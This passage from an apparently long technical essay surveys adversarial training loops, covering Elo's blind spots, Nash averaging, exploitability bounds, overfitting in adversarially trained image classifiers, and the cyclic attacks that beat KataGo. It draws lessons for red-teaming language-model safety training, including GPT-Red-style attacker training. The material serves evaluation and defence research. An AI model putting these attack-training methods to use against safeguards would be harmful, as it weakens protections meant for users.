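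AlphaStar finished above 99.8% of ranked human players. Its opponents faced it through anonymous accounts and could not study it over many games. Vinyals and colleagues acknowledge that the result therefore does not directly measure how exploitable it was.

### Population methods in safety training

Safety researchers have made little use of these methods. No published safety-training loop from 2025 or 2026 appears to use population-based training itself, and most use one attacker and one defender. For example, the 2025 paper *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* treats safety training as a game between two language models, and Bullwinkel and colleagues train a single pair in stages. Pahwa and colleagues found that a single pair collapses onto one strategy, which suggests that more variety could help.

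The closest thing to a league is OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026), an attacker trained against a set of past defenders that included the company's most robust models up to GPT-5.5. Training against many defenders should make the attacker less likely to rely on one model's quirks. This reverses AlphaStar's arrangement, in which each main agent faced many attackers.

Compute is probably one obstacle. Training GPT-Red took roughly as much compute as OpenAI used for the reinforcement learning of its recent GPT-5 production models, and a league would need several such attackers. A less compute-intensive approach would be to train one attacker at a time until it reaches a success threshold or a step limit, save it, and restart from the original weights to train the next. The defender would then train against all the saved attackers.

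## Elo ratings in self-play and what they miss

Researchers widely use Elo ratings to compare language models and to track self-play, in which a model trains against its own latest version. An Elo rating reduces all of a player's results to one number, which can keep rising while a model forgets or cycles through the same strategies. In the AlphaStar experiments, the Elo ratings barely reflected the self-play agent's forgetting.

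### How the ratings work

Arpad Elo designed the system for chess. The gap between two players' ratings predicts how often one will beat the other. If player A's rating is *a* and player B's is *b*, then

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((*b* − *a*)/400))

Equal ratings predict a 50% win rate, a lead of 100 points predicts 64%, and a lead of 400 points predicts 91%. After each game, A's rating changes:

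new *a* = *a* + *K* × (*S* − P(A beats B))

Here *S* is 1 if A won and 0 if A lost, and *K*, often 16 or 32, controls the size of the change. B's rating moves by the same amount in the other direction. If *K* is 32, a player with a 100-point lead gains about 12 points for a win and loses about 20 for a defeat, so surprising results change the ratings more.

*Re-evaluating Evaluation* (Balduzzi et al., 2018) showed that Elo ratings stop drifting when each player's predicted number of wins equals its actual number. The ratings therefore match each player's total wins but not necessarily its results against any particular opponent. In rock-paper-scissors, all three strategies get the same rating, so Elo predicts a 50% win rate even in games where the winner is certain.

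### A rating describes a pool of opponents

Elo predicts results from the gaps between ratings, so adding 500 points to every rating changes no prediction. A rating therefore measures skill relative to a given pool of players, as Vadori and Savani explain in *Ordinal Potential-based Player Rating* (2023). *The Token Games* (2026), which rates language models on puzzles they set each other, anchors its ratings by giving the alphabetically first model 1,000 points.

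Hamilton, Kalenkova and Roughan (2024) proved in *Elo Ratings in the Presense of Intransitivity* that if no set of ratings can reproduce the true win rates, the final ratings also depend on how often each pair meets. When players meet only in a chain, the rating gap between any two of them is the sum of the gaps between neighbours along the chain.

Self-play often produces such a chain. In an invented example, version 1 of a model favours rock, version 2 favours paper, version 3 favours scissors, and version 4 plays exactly like version 1. Each version beats its predecessor 70% of the time, which corresponds to an Elo gap of 147 points.

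| Version | Rating if each version plays only its neighbours | Rating if every version plays every other equally often |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 147 | 35 |
| 3 | 294 | −35 |
| 4 | 442 | 0 |

The chained ratings predict that version 4 will beat version 1 in 93% of games, but it actually wins 50%. A chained rating cannot fall as long as each version beats the last.

Elo ratings can create the same illusion of progress in a safety-training loop. In the earlier invented example of cycling, each new defender would gain 294 Elo points by cutting attack success from 70% to 30%, although the defenders made no overall progress.

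### Wrong predictions without a cycle

Elo can also fail when there is no cycle. *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (Lanctot, Larson and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which agent A beats B 55% of the time, B beats C 52% of the time, and A beats C 90% of the time. Ratings fitted to the first two results put A 35 points above B and B 14 points above C. That puts A 49 points above C, which implies that A will beat C only 57% of the time. A could beat C far more often than that if C has a flaw that A can exploit and B cannot.

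If the ratings are fitted to all three results, with equal numbers of games, the prediction for A against C rises to 78%. But it falls again if the pool contains clones (players that perform alike). Lanctot and colleagues calculated a prediction of 63% with ten copies of B, and more copies lower it towards 57%. The copies add no new information, but their games outweigh the one result that shows C's weakness.

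Clones can also change how Elo ranks the players. In the rock-paper-scissors table, version 4 is a clone of version 1. A full set of matches among the first three versions would give them equal ratings, but adding version 4 puts version 2 on top because it beats both copies. A safety team that saves an attacker after every small update will collect many near-clones, and a defender that handles that family of attacks well will be rated stronger than it is.

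Elo can rank the best player second. *On the Limitations of the Elo, Real-World Games are Transitive, not Additive* (Bertrand, Czarnecki and Gidel, 2023) describes a case in which the best player narrowly beats both rivals, while the second-best beats the third easily. If the best player wins 55% of games against each rival and the second-best wins 95% against the third, the second-best gets the highest rating. A developer who released the top-rated version would then be choosing one that loses to another version more often than it wins.

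### Transitive and cyclic games

*Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games* (Balduzzi, Garnelo and colleagues, 2019) explains when self-play can be expected to work. It covers games in which one side's gain is the other's loss and both sides choose from the same set of agents. The payoff φ(*v*, *w*) is positive when agent *v* beats agent *w*.

In a transitive game, each agent has a single strength *f*, and φ(*v*, *w*) = *f*(*v*) − *f*(*w*). (Many researchers use "transitive" more loosely, for any game without cycles.) The Elo model is similar but uses an S-shaped curve to convert the difference in strength into a probability of winning. In both cases, a change that helps against one opponent helps against all. Self-play works especially well under the Elo model because an agent's latest version is always a close match, which makes disengagement unlikely.

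In a cyclic game, each agent's payoffs average to zero over all opponents, so an agent that beats some opponents must lose to others. Balduzzi and colleagues proved that every game of the kind they studied is the sum of a transitive part and a cyclic part.

Their simplest cyclic example is the disc game. Each agent is a point in a disc, with coordinates (*v*₁, *v*₂), and the payoff is

φ(*v*, *w*) = *v*₁*w*₂ − *v*₂*w*₁

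Agent *v*'s score against agent *w* is the product of their distances from the centre and the sine of the anticlockwise angle from *v* to *w*. An agent therefore beats any opponent less than half a turn anticlockwise from it, and it can beat its own latest version by moving a little clockwise.

Suppose the disc has a radius of 1 and each new version moves 30 degrees clockwise around the rim. Each version beats its predecessor with a payoff of 0.5, and version 13 is back where version 1 was. Bertrand and colleagues use a form of the game in which the payoff sets the log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio of wins to losses, so a payoff of 0.5 means a 62% win rate and a gain of 87 Elo points per version in a chained rating. By version 13 the rating has risen by more than 1,000 points, although the agent plays exactly as it did at the start. Self-play can repeat this cycle forever.

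Even a cross-play matrix can miss the cycle if the run is too short. Version 6 beats all five of its predecessors, which looks like historical progress. The cycle shows up only when version 7 ties with version 1 and version 8 loses to it. Many safety-training loops run for only three or four rounds, too few to reveal a cycle of this length.

### Where cycles are strongest

How much cycling a developer should expect depends on the game. In *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops*, Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues (2020) argued that games people enjoy playing are shaped like a spinning top, if height represents skill and width the amount of cycling. The worst strategies lose to almost everything, the best beat almost everything, and in between are many styles that beat one another in cycles.

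Czarnecki and colleagues proved that Go contains one of these cycles with at least 2^1000 strategies. Two players can use their early moves to tell each other which strategy they are following, then deliberately win or lose according to any table of results. Go has enough room for these signals to make a cycle that long. Nobody trying to win would play this way, so the proof does not show that training will run into these cycles.

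Their experiments are more relevant to training. They sampled about 1,000 agents of varying strength for each of several games, including tic-tac-toe and Connect Four. A simple learning procedure then kept a population of agents and repeatedly replaced the oldest member with the weakest available agent that could beat the population on average. Small populations got stuck in cycles. Above a critical size, which varied by game, the population nearly always reached the strongest strategies, but no population was large enough to do so in the disc game.

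If safety training had the same shape, cycling would fade as both sides became stronger. But the theory assumes that both sides choose from the same strategies, and attackers and defenders do not. It also does not clearly fit all games. *Navigating the Landscape of Multiplayer Games* (2020) reports that the number of cyclic relations correlated strongly with the strength of the strategies in data from the AlphaStar league, but not in the board game Hex.

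### Adding more numbers to the rating

One alternative, multidimensional Elo, gives each player a rating and at least one extra pair of numbers. With one pair, (*x*, *y*), the predicted log-odds of A beating B are

*a* − *b* + *x*(A)*y*(B) − *y*(A)*x*(B)

with ratings measured in units of log-odds. The last two terms are a disc game added to ordinary Elo, and further pairs can represent more complicated cycles. Balduzzi and colleagues tested the method on eight Go programs, three of which formed a cycle: two variants of DeepMind's AlphaGo and an older program called Zen.

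| Match | Observed win rate | Elo prediction | Multidimensional Elo |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo with value network beats AlphaGo with policy network | 70% | 41% | 72% |
| AlphaGo with policy network beats Zen | 100% | 67% | 98% |
| Zen beats AlphaGo with value network | 60% | 42% | 55% |

Elo picked the wrong favourite in two of the three matches, while multidimensional Elo picked the right one in all three. Some improvement was likely anyway, since extra parameters let a model fit results more closely.

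Lanctot and colleagues note that clones can still distort multidimensional Elo. Vadori and Savani proved that the method's transitive part can also rank players in the wrong order, even when there are no cycles. Their own variant compresses the difference between narrow and large wins, fits Elo ratings, and then reverses the compression. It always ranks players correctly if there are no cycles or ties.

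### Nash equilibrium and Nash averaging

Another approach gives up on finding a single best player and looks for the mixture of players that is hardest to beat. This requires the idea of a Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies from which neither side can gain by changing its own. Let *v*(π, β) be the average score of strategy π against opponent β, whose score is the exact opposite. The pair (π\*, β\*) is a Nash equilibrium if, for every alternative π and β,

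*v*(π, β\*) ≤ *v*(π\*, β\*) ≤ *v*(π\*, β)

The first inequality means that the player cannot do better against β\*, and the second that the opponent cannot do better against π\*. The score at equilibrium, *v*\*, is called the value of the game. A player who uses π\* is guaranteed at least this average score against any opponent, which is why some language-model researchers treat an equilibrium as a safety guarantee. In rock-paper-scissors, the equilibrium is for both players to choose each move with probability 1/3.

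Nash averaging, which Balduzzi and colleagues proposed, treats a table of results as a zero-sum game between two sides, each of which picks a mixture of players. A player's score is its average result against the equilibrium mixture. If several equilibria exist, the method uses the one that spreads weight most evenly across players. Copies of a player share the weight that one of them would have had, so adding copies doesn't change any player's score.

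The method also works when agents face tasks, or defenders face attackers. In the earlier invented matrix in which defender 4 had forgotten how to stop attacker 1, the equilibrium mixture of attackers is 30% attacker 1 and 70% attacker 4. It gives these attack success rates:

| Method of averaging | Defender 3 | Defender 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Equal weight for each of the four attackers | 26% | 35% |
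| The same, with ten copies of attacker 3 instead of one | 29% | 21% |
| Nash averaging, with or without the copies | 37% | 37% |

Adding copies of attacker 3 reverses the simple ranking but leaves the Nash average unchanged. However, Nash averaging gives no weight to attackers 2 and 3, and it rates two defenders as equal even though they have very different weaknesses.

When Balduzzi and colleagues applied Nash averaging to 20 agents on 54 Atari video games, human players tied with the best AI agents. They concluded that AI agents had appeared superhuman because the set of games was skewed towards what they did well. They also warn that the method depends on the quality of the players and tasks in the table, and that a small change in the data can change the weights sharply. Lanctot and colleagues add that it discards many tasks and requires comparable scores. They prefer to treat each task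 as a voter that ranks the agents, which lets the evaluator decide how much each task counts. Neither method can account for an attack that is missing from the table.

### Exploitability and its lower bound

Exploitability covers every possible opponent, whether or not it is in the pool. For a strategy π, it is

exploitability(π) = *v*\* − min over all β of *v*(π, β)

Exploitability is how far a strategy's worst result falls short of the score that perfect play could guarantee. The opponent that causes this result is called a best response. Some researchers average exploitability over the two players. In the disc game, an agent's exploitability is its distance from the centre multiplied by the disc's radius, so all 13 versions on the rim are equally exploitable, no matter how much their chained rating has risen.

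If a safety-training loop scores only attack success, a defender can guarantee a perfect score by refusing everything, so any defender's exploitability is the success rate of the best possible attacker. If usefulness also counts, nobody knows the value of the game (the best score a defender can guarantee), so a team can measure how badly a defender does against its attackers but not how much better a defender could do.

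Large games have too many positions for anyone to calculate a best response. Researchers instead freeze the strategy and search for an opponent that beats it, or train one. Any such opponent, β′, is one of the opponents in the minimum, so it cannot do more damage than the best response:

exploitability(π) ≥ *v*\* − *v*(π, β′)

Apart from sampling error, the result is therefore a lower bound on how exploitable the strategy is. The strategy may be highly exploitable even if the attack fails.

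Lisý and Bowling (2016), in *Equilibrium Approximation Quality of Current No-Limit Poker Bots*, showed that tournament results can miss large weaknesses. In a 2016 competition, the margin in each match between the top three programs was under 24 thousandths of a big blind (a compulsory bet) per hand. A simple search that knew a program's full strategy and looked one action ahead won more than 3,180 thousandths per hand from each competition program they tested, while a player who folded every hand would have lost only 750.

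The same search could also fail badly. Lisý and Bowling tried it on another program, which considered only a few bet sizes but distinguished all possible hands.

| Opponent | Units won per hand |
|---|---|
| Search limited to the program's own bet sizes | −536 |
| Exact best response with the same limits | 90 |
| Search with 56 betting options throughout | 1,607 |
| Search with 56 betting options, in the last two betting rounds only | 2,403 |

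A team that ran only the first search would have seen its attacker lose heavily and might have concluded that the program was sound. The last two rows show that more freedom does not always make an attacker stronger. The search bet too early when it could, so restricting it to later rounds raised the bound.

In *Approximate Exploitability*, Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues (2020) replaced the hand-designed search with a trained one. In two games small enough to compute exploitability exactly, their neural-network attackers found between 86% and 97% of it. In a larger poker game, the trained attacker found 99% of the exploitability of a player that acted at random, while the older search found 65%. Against a player that always called, the trained attacker found 69% and the older search found 99%. Neither was better against both players, which is a reason to use more than one attacker. A safety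 team could similarly calibrate its attackers by planting a known weakness in a model and checking whether they find it.

In chess, the trained attacker learned to beat an early version of an agent but not later ones, even though the final agent was far from perfect and could not beat the chess engine Stockfish above level 5. Timbers and colleagues suggest that the attacker failed against the later versions because it never won at the start and so had nothing to learn from. In a safety-training loop, a fresh attacker that never gets past a refusal may fail for the same reason. In Go, however, their attacker found a highly effective exploit, as later attackers did against stronger Go programs.

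A strong general player is not necessarily a good attacker. In one small poker game against a weak opponent, a strategy very close to equilibrium won only 30% of what a best response could have won. Equilibrium play protects against losses but is not tailored to an opponent's particular flaws.

Exploitability can also fail to separate strong players from weak ones. A strong chess player with one losing line and a player that always resigns are equally exploitable, because a perfect opponent beats both every time. Timbers and colleagues therefore suggest also measuring how much training an attacker needs to find an exploit. In their Go experiments, the attacker took longer to find one when its opponent had more time to search.

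### When Elo is still useful

Elo ratings are informative when the pool of players is fixed, some opponents have known strength, and the win rates they predict match the results. *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (Jones, 2021) came close to meeting these conditions. Jones trained about 200 models to play Hex and saved versions of them throughout training. On each board size, every saved version played every other 1,024 times. A program called MoHex plays perfectly on boards of up to 9 × 9, so Jones set its rating to zero. A rating of −50 then meant, in every run, that the agent would win about 43% of its games against perfect play.

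Few fields have a perfect player to anchor a rating scale, but opponents that never change can also anchor one. *Causal Masking on Spatial Data* (2025) rated chess models by playing 1,000 games against each of 11 levels of Stockfish. A safety team could similarly use a fixed set of saved attackers, if they are kept out of training. Several anchors are better than one, since *JudgeArena* (2026) warns that comparing models with a single baseline can give cyclic results.

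Fixing one player's rating does not by itself make ratings comparable over time. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) sets an old version of GPT-4 to 1,000, but its models share a common scale because their ratings come from a single fit to about 1.8 million comparisons. Ratings also depend on the judge, which could easily account for a gain of 30 points. When *JudgeArena* replaced human judges with a language model, ratings changed by 54 points on average, equivalent to the difference between a 50% and a 58% win rate.

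The predictions need checking pair by pair, since ratings match the totals by design. Balduzzi and colleagues give an exact test for any three players, which adds the log-odds of A beating B, B beating C and C beating A. The sum is zero if Elo ratings can describe the results. It is 2.5 for the cycle of 70% wins and −1.9 for the example with win rates of 55%, 52% and 90%. With 100 games per pair between equal players, chance alone would typically move the sum about 0.35 away from zero.

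Attackers do not play one another, so a safety team can instead check whether the rating gap between two attackers is the same against different defenders. In the earlier invented matrix of steady progress, attacker 4 is 338 points stronger than attacker 1 against defender 1 and 405 points stronger against defender 4, so one rating per attacker fits both results reasonably well. In the matrix with forgetting, attacker 4 is 338 points stronger against defender 1 but 182 points weaker against defender 4. No single rating per attacker can fit both of those results, so the team should report the whole matrix instead.

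## Defences that beat only the attacks they were trained on, 2018 to 2024

Between 2018 and 2024, researchers trained attackers and defenders against each other on image classifiers and programs that play Go. A classifier labels a picture correctly or not, and a Go program wins or loses, so failures are easy to score and the scoring is unlikely to mislead. In both fields, defenders that did well against the attacks used in training later failed against new images or slightly different attacks.

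### Adversarial training and robust overfitting

An image classifier can fail when someone alters a picture so slightly that a person would hardly notice. Adversarial training teaches a network to resist such changes by training it on altered images. It approximately solves

min over θ of Σ [ max over δ of ℓ(*f*(*x* + δ; θ), *y*) ]

Here *x* is an image, *y* is its correct label, θ stands for the weights of the network *f*, and δ is the change made to the image, which has a size limit. The loss ℓ is high when the network is wrong. The attacker chooses δ to reach the inner maximum, and the defender adjusts θ to reach the outer minimum. The usual attack, projected gradient descent (PGD), takes several small steps. Each step nudges every colour value in the direction that raises the loss, then trims any change that exceeds the limit. This is a safety-training loop in which each round lasts for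 one batch of images.

Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, studied what happens when this training runs for a long time. They measured robust error, the share of images a network gets wrong under a PGD attack. They trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures of ten kinds of object, for 200 epochs (passes through the training images) and let the attack change each colour value by up to 8 on a scale of 0 to 255. They cut the learning rate at epoch 100, and robust error on test images reached its low of 43.2% shortly afterwards. It then rose to 51.4%, although the loss on attacked training images kept falling. They called this robust overfitting and found it on every set of images they tried.

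| Images | Lowest robust test error during training | Robust test error at the end |
|---|---|---|
| SVHN (house numbers) | 39.0% | 45.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | 43.2% | 51.4% |
| CIFAR-100 | 71.9% | 78.6% |
| ImageNet | 62.7% | 85.5% |

The ImageNet figures come from extra training of a published model, and its final error varied by about nine points.

The networks had learned to resist the attack on their training images. They had not overfitted to the attack itself, because training and testing used the same kind. Ordinary accuracy did not reveal the problem, since error on unaltered CIFAR-10 test images fell slightly, from 13.9% to 13.4%, while robust error rose.

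Early stopping, which means keeping a version from before the decline, recovered almost all of the loss. Rice and colleagues set aside 1,000 training images and kept the version with the lowest robust error on them. With a smaller network, that version had a robust error of 46.9% on the test images. Choosing the version by its error on the test images would have given 46.7%, so the inflated-winner problem was small here. Four standard remedies for overfitting did worse when training ran to the end, with errors between 48.8% and 55.2%. Adding 500,000 images with machine-made labels cut the error to 40.2%, but only with early stopping, because the error swung widely from one epoch to the next.

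The finding also changed how newer training methods compared with the original method, plain PGD training. TRADES, one of the newer methods, had a published robust error of 43.4%, but its error rose to 50.6% when Rice and colleagues ran it to the end. PGD training stopped at its best point reached 42.3% with the same type of network and the same attack. Much of the field's apparent progress had come from the choice of when to stop training.

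### Sudden collapse under a weak attack

PGD training is slow because every update of the network needs several attack steps. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) takes one large step instead. In *Fast is better than free* (2020), Wong, Rice and Kolter found that the accuracy of a network trained with FGSM can fall to 0% under a PGD attack within a couple of epochs. They named this collapse catastrophic overfitting.

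When this happens, the model looks more robust if it is tested only with the training attack. In an example from *Understanding Catastrophic Overfitting in Adversarial Training* (2021), accuracy against PGD collapses around epoch 13, while accuracy against FGSM, the training attack, jumps on both training and test images.

One cause may be a lack of variety in the attacks. When FGSM starts from an unaltered image, it changes each colour value by the full amount allowed or not at all, so a network can learn to resist only those changes. When Wong and colleagues attacked a collapsed network with PGD, the changes tended to fall between those two extremes. *Catastrophic overfitting can be induced with discriminative non-robust features* (2022) describes why FGSM then stops finding the weaknesses that remain. FGSM takes a single step that relies on the loss being nearly linear around each image,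 and during the collapse the loss suddenly becomes much less linear.

Detecting the collapse takes very little compute. At the end of each epoch, Wong and colleagues ran a five-step PGD attack on a single batch of 128 training images and stopped training if accuracy suddenly dropped. With this check, two set-ups kept 39% and 40% accuracy under a much stronger 50-step attack instead of ending at 0%.

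They could also prevent the collapse, at least in short runs, by starting each FGSM step from a random alteration. The best network trained this way reached 46% after 12 minutes of training, while PGD training with the same speed-ups reached 51% in 69 minutes. A weak attacker can therefore be good enough for training if its attacks are varied, but not for checking the result. When Rice and colleagues trained for longer with the recommended step size, the collapse came back.

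The two kinds of overfitting need different tests:

| Test | Robust overfitting | Catastrophic overfitting |
|---|---|---|
| Training attack on training images | Keeps improving | Suddenly improves |
| Training attack on new images | Gets worse | Suddenly improves |
| Stronger attack on training images | Gives no warning | Accuracy falls to 0% |

In a safety-training loop, the new images correspond to harmful requests that training never used, and the stronger attack to a better attacker. A team that tests with only one of these could miss a catastrophic collapse if it keeps the same attacker, or robust overfitting if it reuses the training requests.

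### Attacks on a superhuman Go program

FGSM and PGD are fixed procedures, whereas an attacker in Go can learn new strategies. KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program at the time of these experiments, learned the game through self-play. It searches ahead before each move, and the number of "visits" is roughly how many positions it considers.

Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained attackers against frozen copies of KataGo. An attacker could query KataGo's network to predict its replies but could not see its weights. Each attacker first played weak early versions, then moved to a later version, or to one that searched more, whenever its win rate passed a threshold. If it had started against the strongest version, it would have lost almost every game at first and had little to learn from.

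The first attacker got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead under the scoring rules. It won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without search, after training with 0.13% of KataGo's compute. Wang and colleagues then barred KataGo from passing while a pass could still affect the result, and the attacker lost all 1,000 games against the patched program.

The researchers then trained another attacker against the patched program, which exposed a more serious weakness. Without this second test, the patch would have looked perfect. The new "cyclic" attack gets KataGo to form a large ring of stones around a small group, then captures the whole ring. At 4,096 visits, where KataGo is much stronger than the best human players, the attacker won 96% of games against the patched program and more than 97% against the original. It still won 36 of 50 games when KataGo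 used 10 million visits. KataGo's estimated chance of winning typically stayed above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before the capture.

The attacker beats KataGo but loses to amateurs, who lose to KataGo. The spinning-top theory predicts few such cycles at this level of skill. A Go expert on the team learned the attack from the game records and, without computer help, won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot.

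KataGo's developers responded in December 2022 by starting 0.08% of its self-play games from positions in which a cyclic attack was under way. By May 2023, the original attacker lost all 50 games against a version that used only 32 visits. Wang and colleagues then trained the attacker further against the updated program, and the attacker won 47% of games at 4,096 visits.

*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) followed the contest for another year. One attacker won 65% of games against the December 2023 version of KataGo at 4,096 visits, using a new variant of the cyclic attack. Another won 91% at 512 visits by getting KataGo to give away two stones for no benefit. The developers added positions from both attackers to KataGo's training, which cut their win rates to 3% and 0%. Another cyclic attacker then beat the May 2024 version in 75% of games at 4,096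 visits and 56% at 65,536.

### Nine rounds of attack and defence

Only a small fraction of KataGo's own training dealt with these attacks. Tseng and colleagues tested whether a dedicated loop would work better. They began with the June 2022 version of KataGo and the original cyclic attacker, and each round had three steps:

1. Train the defender on a mixture of self-play (82% of games) and games against a frozen copy of the latest attacker (18%), until its win rate against that attacker levels off.
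2. Choose among the saved versions of the defender by win rate, favouring versions whose neighbours also did well, since an isolated peak is more likely to be luck.
3. Freeze the defender and train the attacker against it, until the attacker wins most games at a chosen level of search or reaches a compute limit.

Attacker 1 trained against defender 1, defender 2 then trained against attacker 1, and so on up to attacker 9.

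The training included self-play games to preserve ordinary skill, much as a language-model loop includes harmless requests. They preserved most of it, though the original KataGo still won 66% of its games against defender 9 at 4,096 visits.

The first step's stopping rule is a convergence check. In round 1, the defender's win rate levelled off after 14 GPU-days (a GPU-day is one day's work by one graphics processor), but the researchers continued to 61 GPU-days in the hope of reaching 100%. In round 9, the defender's win rate stayed at about 97% throughout on the easier test, at 300 visits, but rose from 49% to 74% on the harder one, at 8 visits. A convergence check on the easier test alone would have missed this improvement.

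Tseng and colleagues' cross-play matrix showed both sides improving over the rounds, with no cycling. With at least 16 visits, each defender usually beat the attacker it had trained against and all earlier ones. Attackers also usually did well against earlier defenders. The defenders' training data unintentionally retained games from every previous round, which probably helped prevent forgetting. The attackers' data did not go back that far, so their success suggests that new attacks also worked on old defenders.

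Defender 9 beat attackers 1 to 8, but attacker 9, trained against the frozen defender 9, won 59% of games against it at 4,096 visits and 42% at 65,536. *Beyond the Board* (2024), a summary of the work by the research organisation FAR.AI, concludes that the defenders' robustness "does not transfer to unseen adversaries".

Attacker 9 built on the training of all the attackers before it, which an outsider would not have. Tseng and colleagues therefore also trained a fresh attacker that had never played against defenders 1 to 8. It started from an early version of the original attacker, saved before it had learned the cyclic attack. The fresh attacker won 81% of games against defender 9 at 512 visits, and training it took less than 5% of the compute used to produce defender 9. A second fresh attacker, which started from the finished cyclic attacker, won 91%.

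Both found new forms of the cyclic attack, as did all nine attackers in the loop. The rings differed in size, position and the shape of the group inside them. A person would see these as variations on one trick, and someone who knows how to stop one can almost certainly stop the others. Over nine rounds, the defenders played many games but faced only one broad type of attack. They learned to handle the variants they had met without learning the general principle.

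### Rounds in which the attacker was stuck

Attackers 5, 6 and 8 did badly against the defenders they had trained against, at 16 visits or more. A developer who looked only at the in-loop scores might have stopped after round 5 and reported a robust defender. That report would have been wrong, because the matrix shows that attacker 9 later beat every defender, even at 4,096 visits.

| Attacker | GPU-days of training in that round | Most visits the defender used in training |
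|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1,195 | 256 |
| 5 | 862 | 32 |
| 6 | 304 | 16 |
| 7 | 491 | 64 |
| 8 | 308 | 16 |
| 9 | 1,005 | 512 |

Attackers 6 and 8 had little training, but attacker 5 had nearly as much as attacker 9. Tseng and colleagues suspect that the weak attackers got stuck refining the first attack that partly worked. They cannot rule out that defenders 5, 6 and 8 took longer to beat, but they saw no evidence that fewer attacks worked on these defenders.

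Sometimes the attacker stalled because of its training schedule. In round 4, the researchers moved the attacker straight to a defender using 64 visits. The attacker won 3% of games and did not seem to be improving. It did better after they started the defender at 4 visits and increased the number from there. In round 7, they planned to stop at 200 million training steps, but the attacker's win rate began to rise faster at 190 million, so they let it run to 372 million. The original cyclic attacker had also made little progress for a few hundred GPU-days before it suddenly found a strategy that worked against heavy search.

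A safety team could restart a stalled attacker, train it for longer or give it an easier starting point. The team could also test later attackers on the earlier defender, which requires no new training. If a later attacker succeeds easily, the earlier plateau probably occurred because the earlier attacker failed to find the defender's weaknesses.

### Attacker compute as a measure of robustness

The nine rounds did make KataGo harder to attack when it searched a lot. The original attacker had gone quickly from beating KataGo at low search to beating it at high search, but the two fresh attackers won only 4% and 5% of games against defender 9 at 4,096 visits, and their progress had levelled off.

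The loop had achieved much less at low search. The first fresh attacker was winning more than 60% of games at 256 visits after 500 GPU-days, sooner than the original attacker had learned to exploit the original KataGo.

The table compares the main attacks. The compute figures include the training of any earlier attacker from which the attacker started.

| Defender | Attacker | Attacker's compute as a share of the defender's | Wins at 512 visits | Wins at 4,096 visits | Wins at 65,536 visits |
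|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, June 2022 | Original cyclic attacker | 10% | – | 97% | – |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Retrained cyclic attacker | 9% | – | 75% | 56% |
| Defender 9 | Attacker 9 | 26% | – | 59% | 42% |
| Defender 9 | First fresh attacker | 5% | 81% | 4% | – |
| Defender 9 | Second fresh attacker | 9% | 91% | 5% | – |

(Wang and colleagues put the first compute figure at 14%, because they used a lower estimate of KataGo's own compute.)

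Every defender in the table loses often to at least one attacker. For such cases, Timbers and colleagues suggested measuring how much training an attacker needs. Tseng and colleagues later defined such a measure, training-compute robustness. For a chosen level *p*, it is the least compute needed to train an attacker that wins at least a share 1 − *p* of its games against the defender while using no more compute per move than the defender does. If *p* is 50%, this amount cannot exceed the defender's own training compute, because repeating the defender's training would produce an attacker that wins half its games against the defender.

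Nobody can try every way of training an attacker, so a successful attack gives only an upper bound on the compute needed to reach the target and a lower bound on exploitability. If an attacker reaches the target after 1,000 GPU-days, a better method might do it in 100. An unsuccessful attack shows only that the method failed within its compute budget.

Attacker compute is still a better guide to when to stop than the in-loop attack success rate, because it measures how hard someone tried to break the defence, which a success rate of 3% does not. Developers can also compare it with the compute available to real attackers. It can show progress even when attackers eventually break every defence, as long as the compute they need keeps rising.

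The compute an attack needs depends heavily on what the attacker starts with. Training the attacker that beat the May 2024 version of KataGo took 3,671 GPU-days in total, or 9% of the defender's compute. But it started from an existing attacker, and the additional training took only 293 GPU-days, or 0.7%. Counting only the additional training, attacker 9's share falls from 26% to 3.6%. Once an attack is public, the lower figure is the relevant one, because other people can start from that attack too.

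Reporting the attacker's compute as a share of the defender's can also mislead. The share halves if a developer uses twice as much compute to train the defender without making it harder to beat, and rises if the developer finds a way to train an equally robust defender with less compute. It is safer to report the attacker's absolute compute as well.

A safety team could turn the measure into a stopping rule. After each round, it would freeze the defender, train several fresh attackers with the same method from the same starting point, and record how much compute each needed to reach a fixed attack success rate, such as 20%. The team would need several runs because Tseng and colleagues found that an attacker's progress was hard to predict and seemed to depend on where it started. If the compute needed stopped rising over successive rounds, further rounds would probably add little protection,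 whatever the in-loop score. If no attacker reached 20%, the team could report only that the compute needed exceeded its budget for that method.

Such a rule would take a lot of compute. Over the nine rounds, training the attackers took 5,114 GPU-days, about 18 times the 282 needed to train the defenders. Tseng and colleagues identify attacker training as the bottleneck and suggest looking for faster ways to generate varied attacks.

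### Changing the network

Another possible defence was to change the type of network. KataGo uses a convolutional network, which combines information from small neighbourhoods of the board, and its developer had suggested that this might be why it misjudged large rings. Tseng and colleagues trained a Go program with a vision transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board more directly. The original attacker won only 2.5% of games against it at 512 visits. After further training against the new program, the attacker won 78%, even though the program now used 65,536 visits.

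Wu, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *ResTNet*, alternated convolutional and transformer layers in one network. They trained this mixed network and a purely convolutional one on a million games by strong amateurs. Both then played the cyclic attacker from 24 openings that already contained a circular pattern, with 30 games per opening. The attacker succeeded 70.4% of the time against the convolutional network and 23.9% against the mixed one. The mixed network also predicted more accurately who would end up owning each part of the board. A later version of the paper, *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (Ju, Wu and colleagues, 2024), gives the same attack figures and reports that the design also improved play in Hex.

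The mixed network clearly handled those 24 openings better, but Wu and colleagues tested it against an existing attacker rather than training a new one. The vision transformer had done even better against an existing attacker, but lost most of its games once the attacker adapted.

### What carries over to language models

Tseng and colleagues chose Go because they expected it to favour robustness. Go programs play far better than people, an attacker has a limited set of legal moves, and playing well does not conflict with resisting attack. Language models accept almost any text, and making them refuse more attacks can make them less useful. If those were the only differences, robustness would be harder to achieve in language models than in Go.

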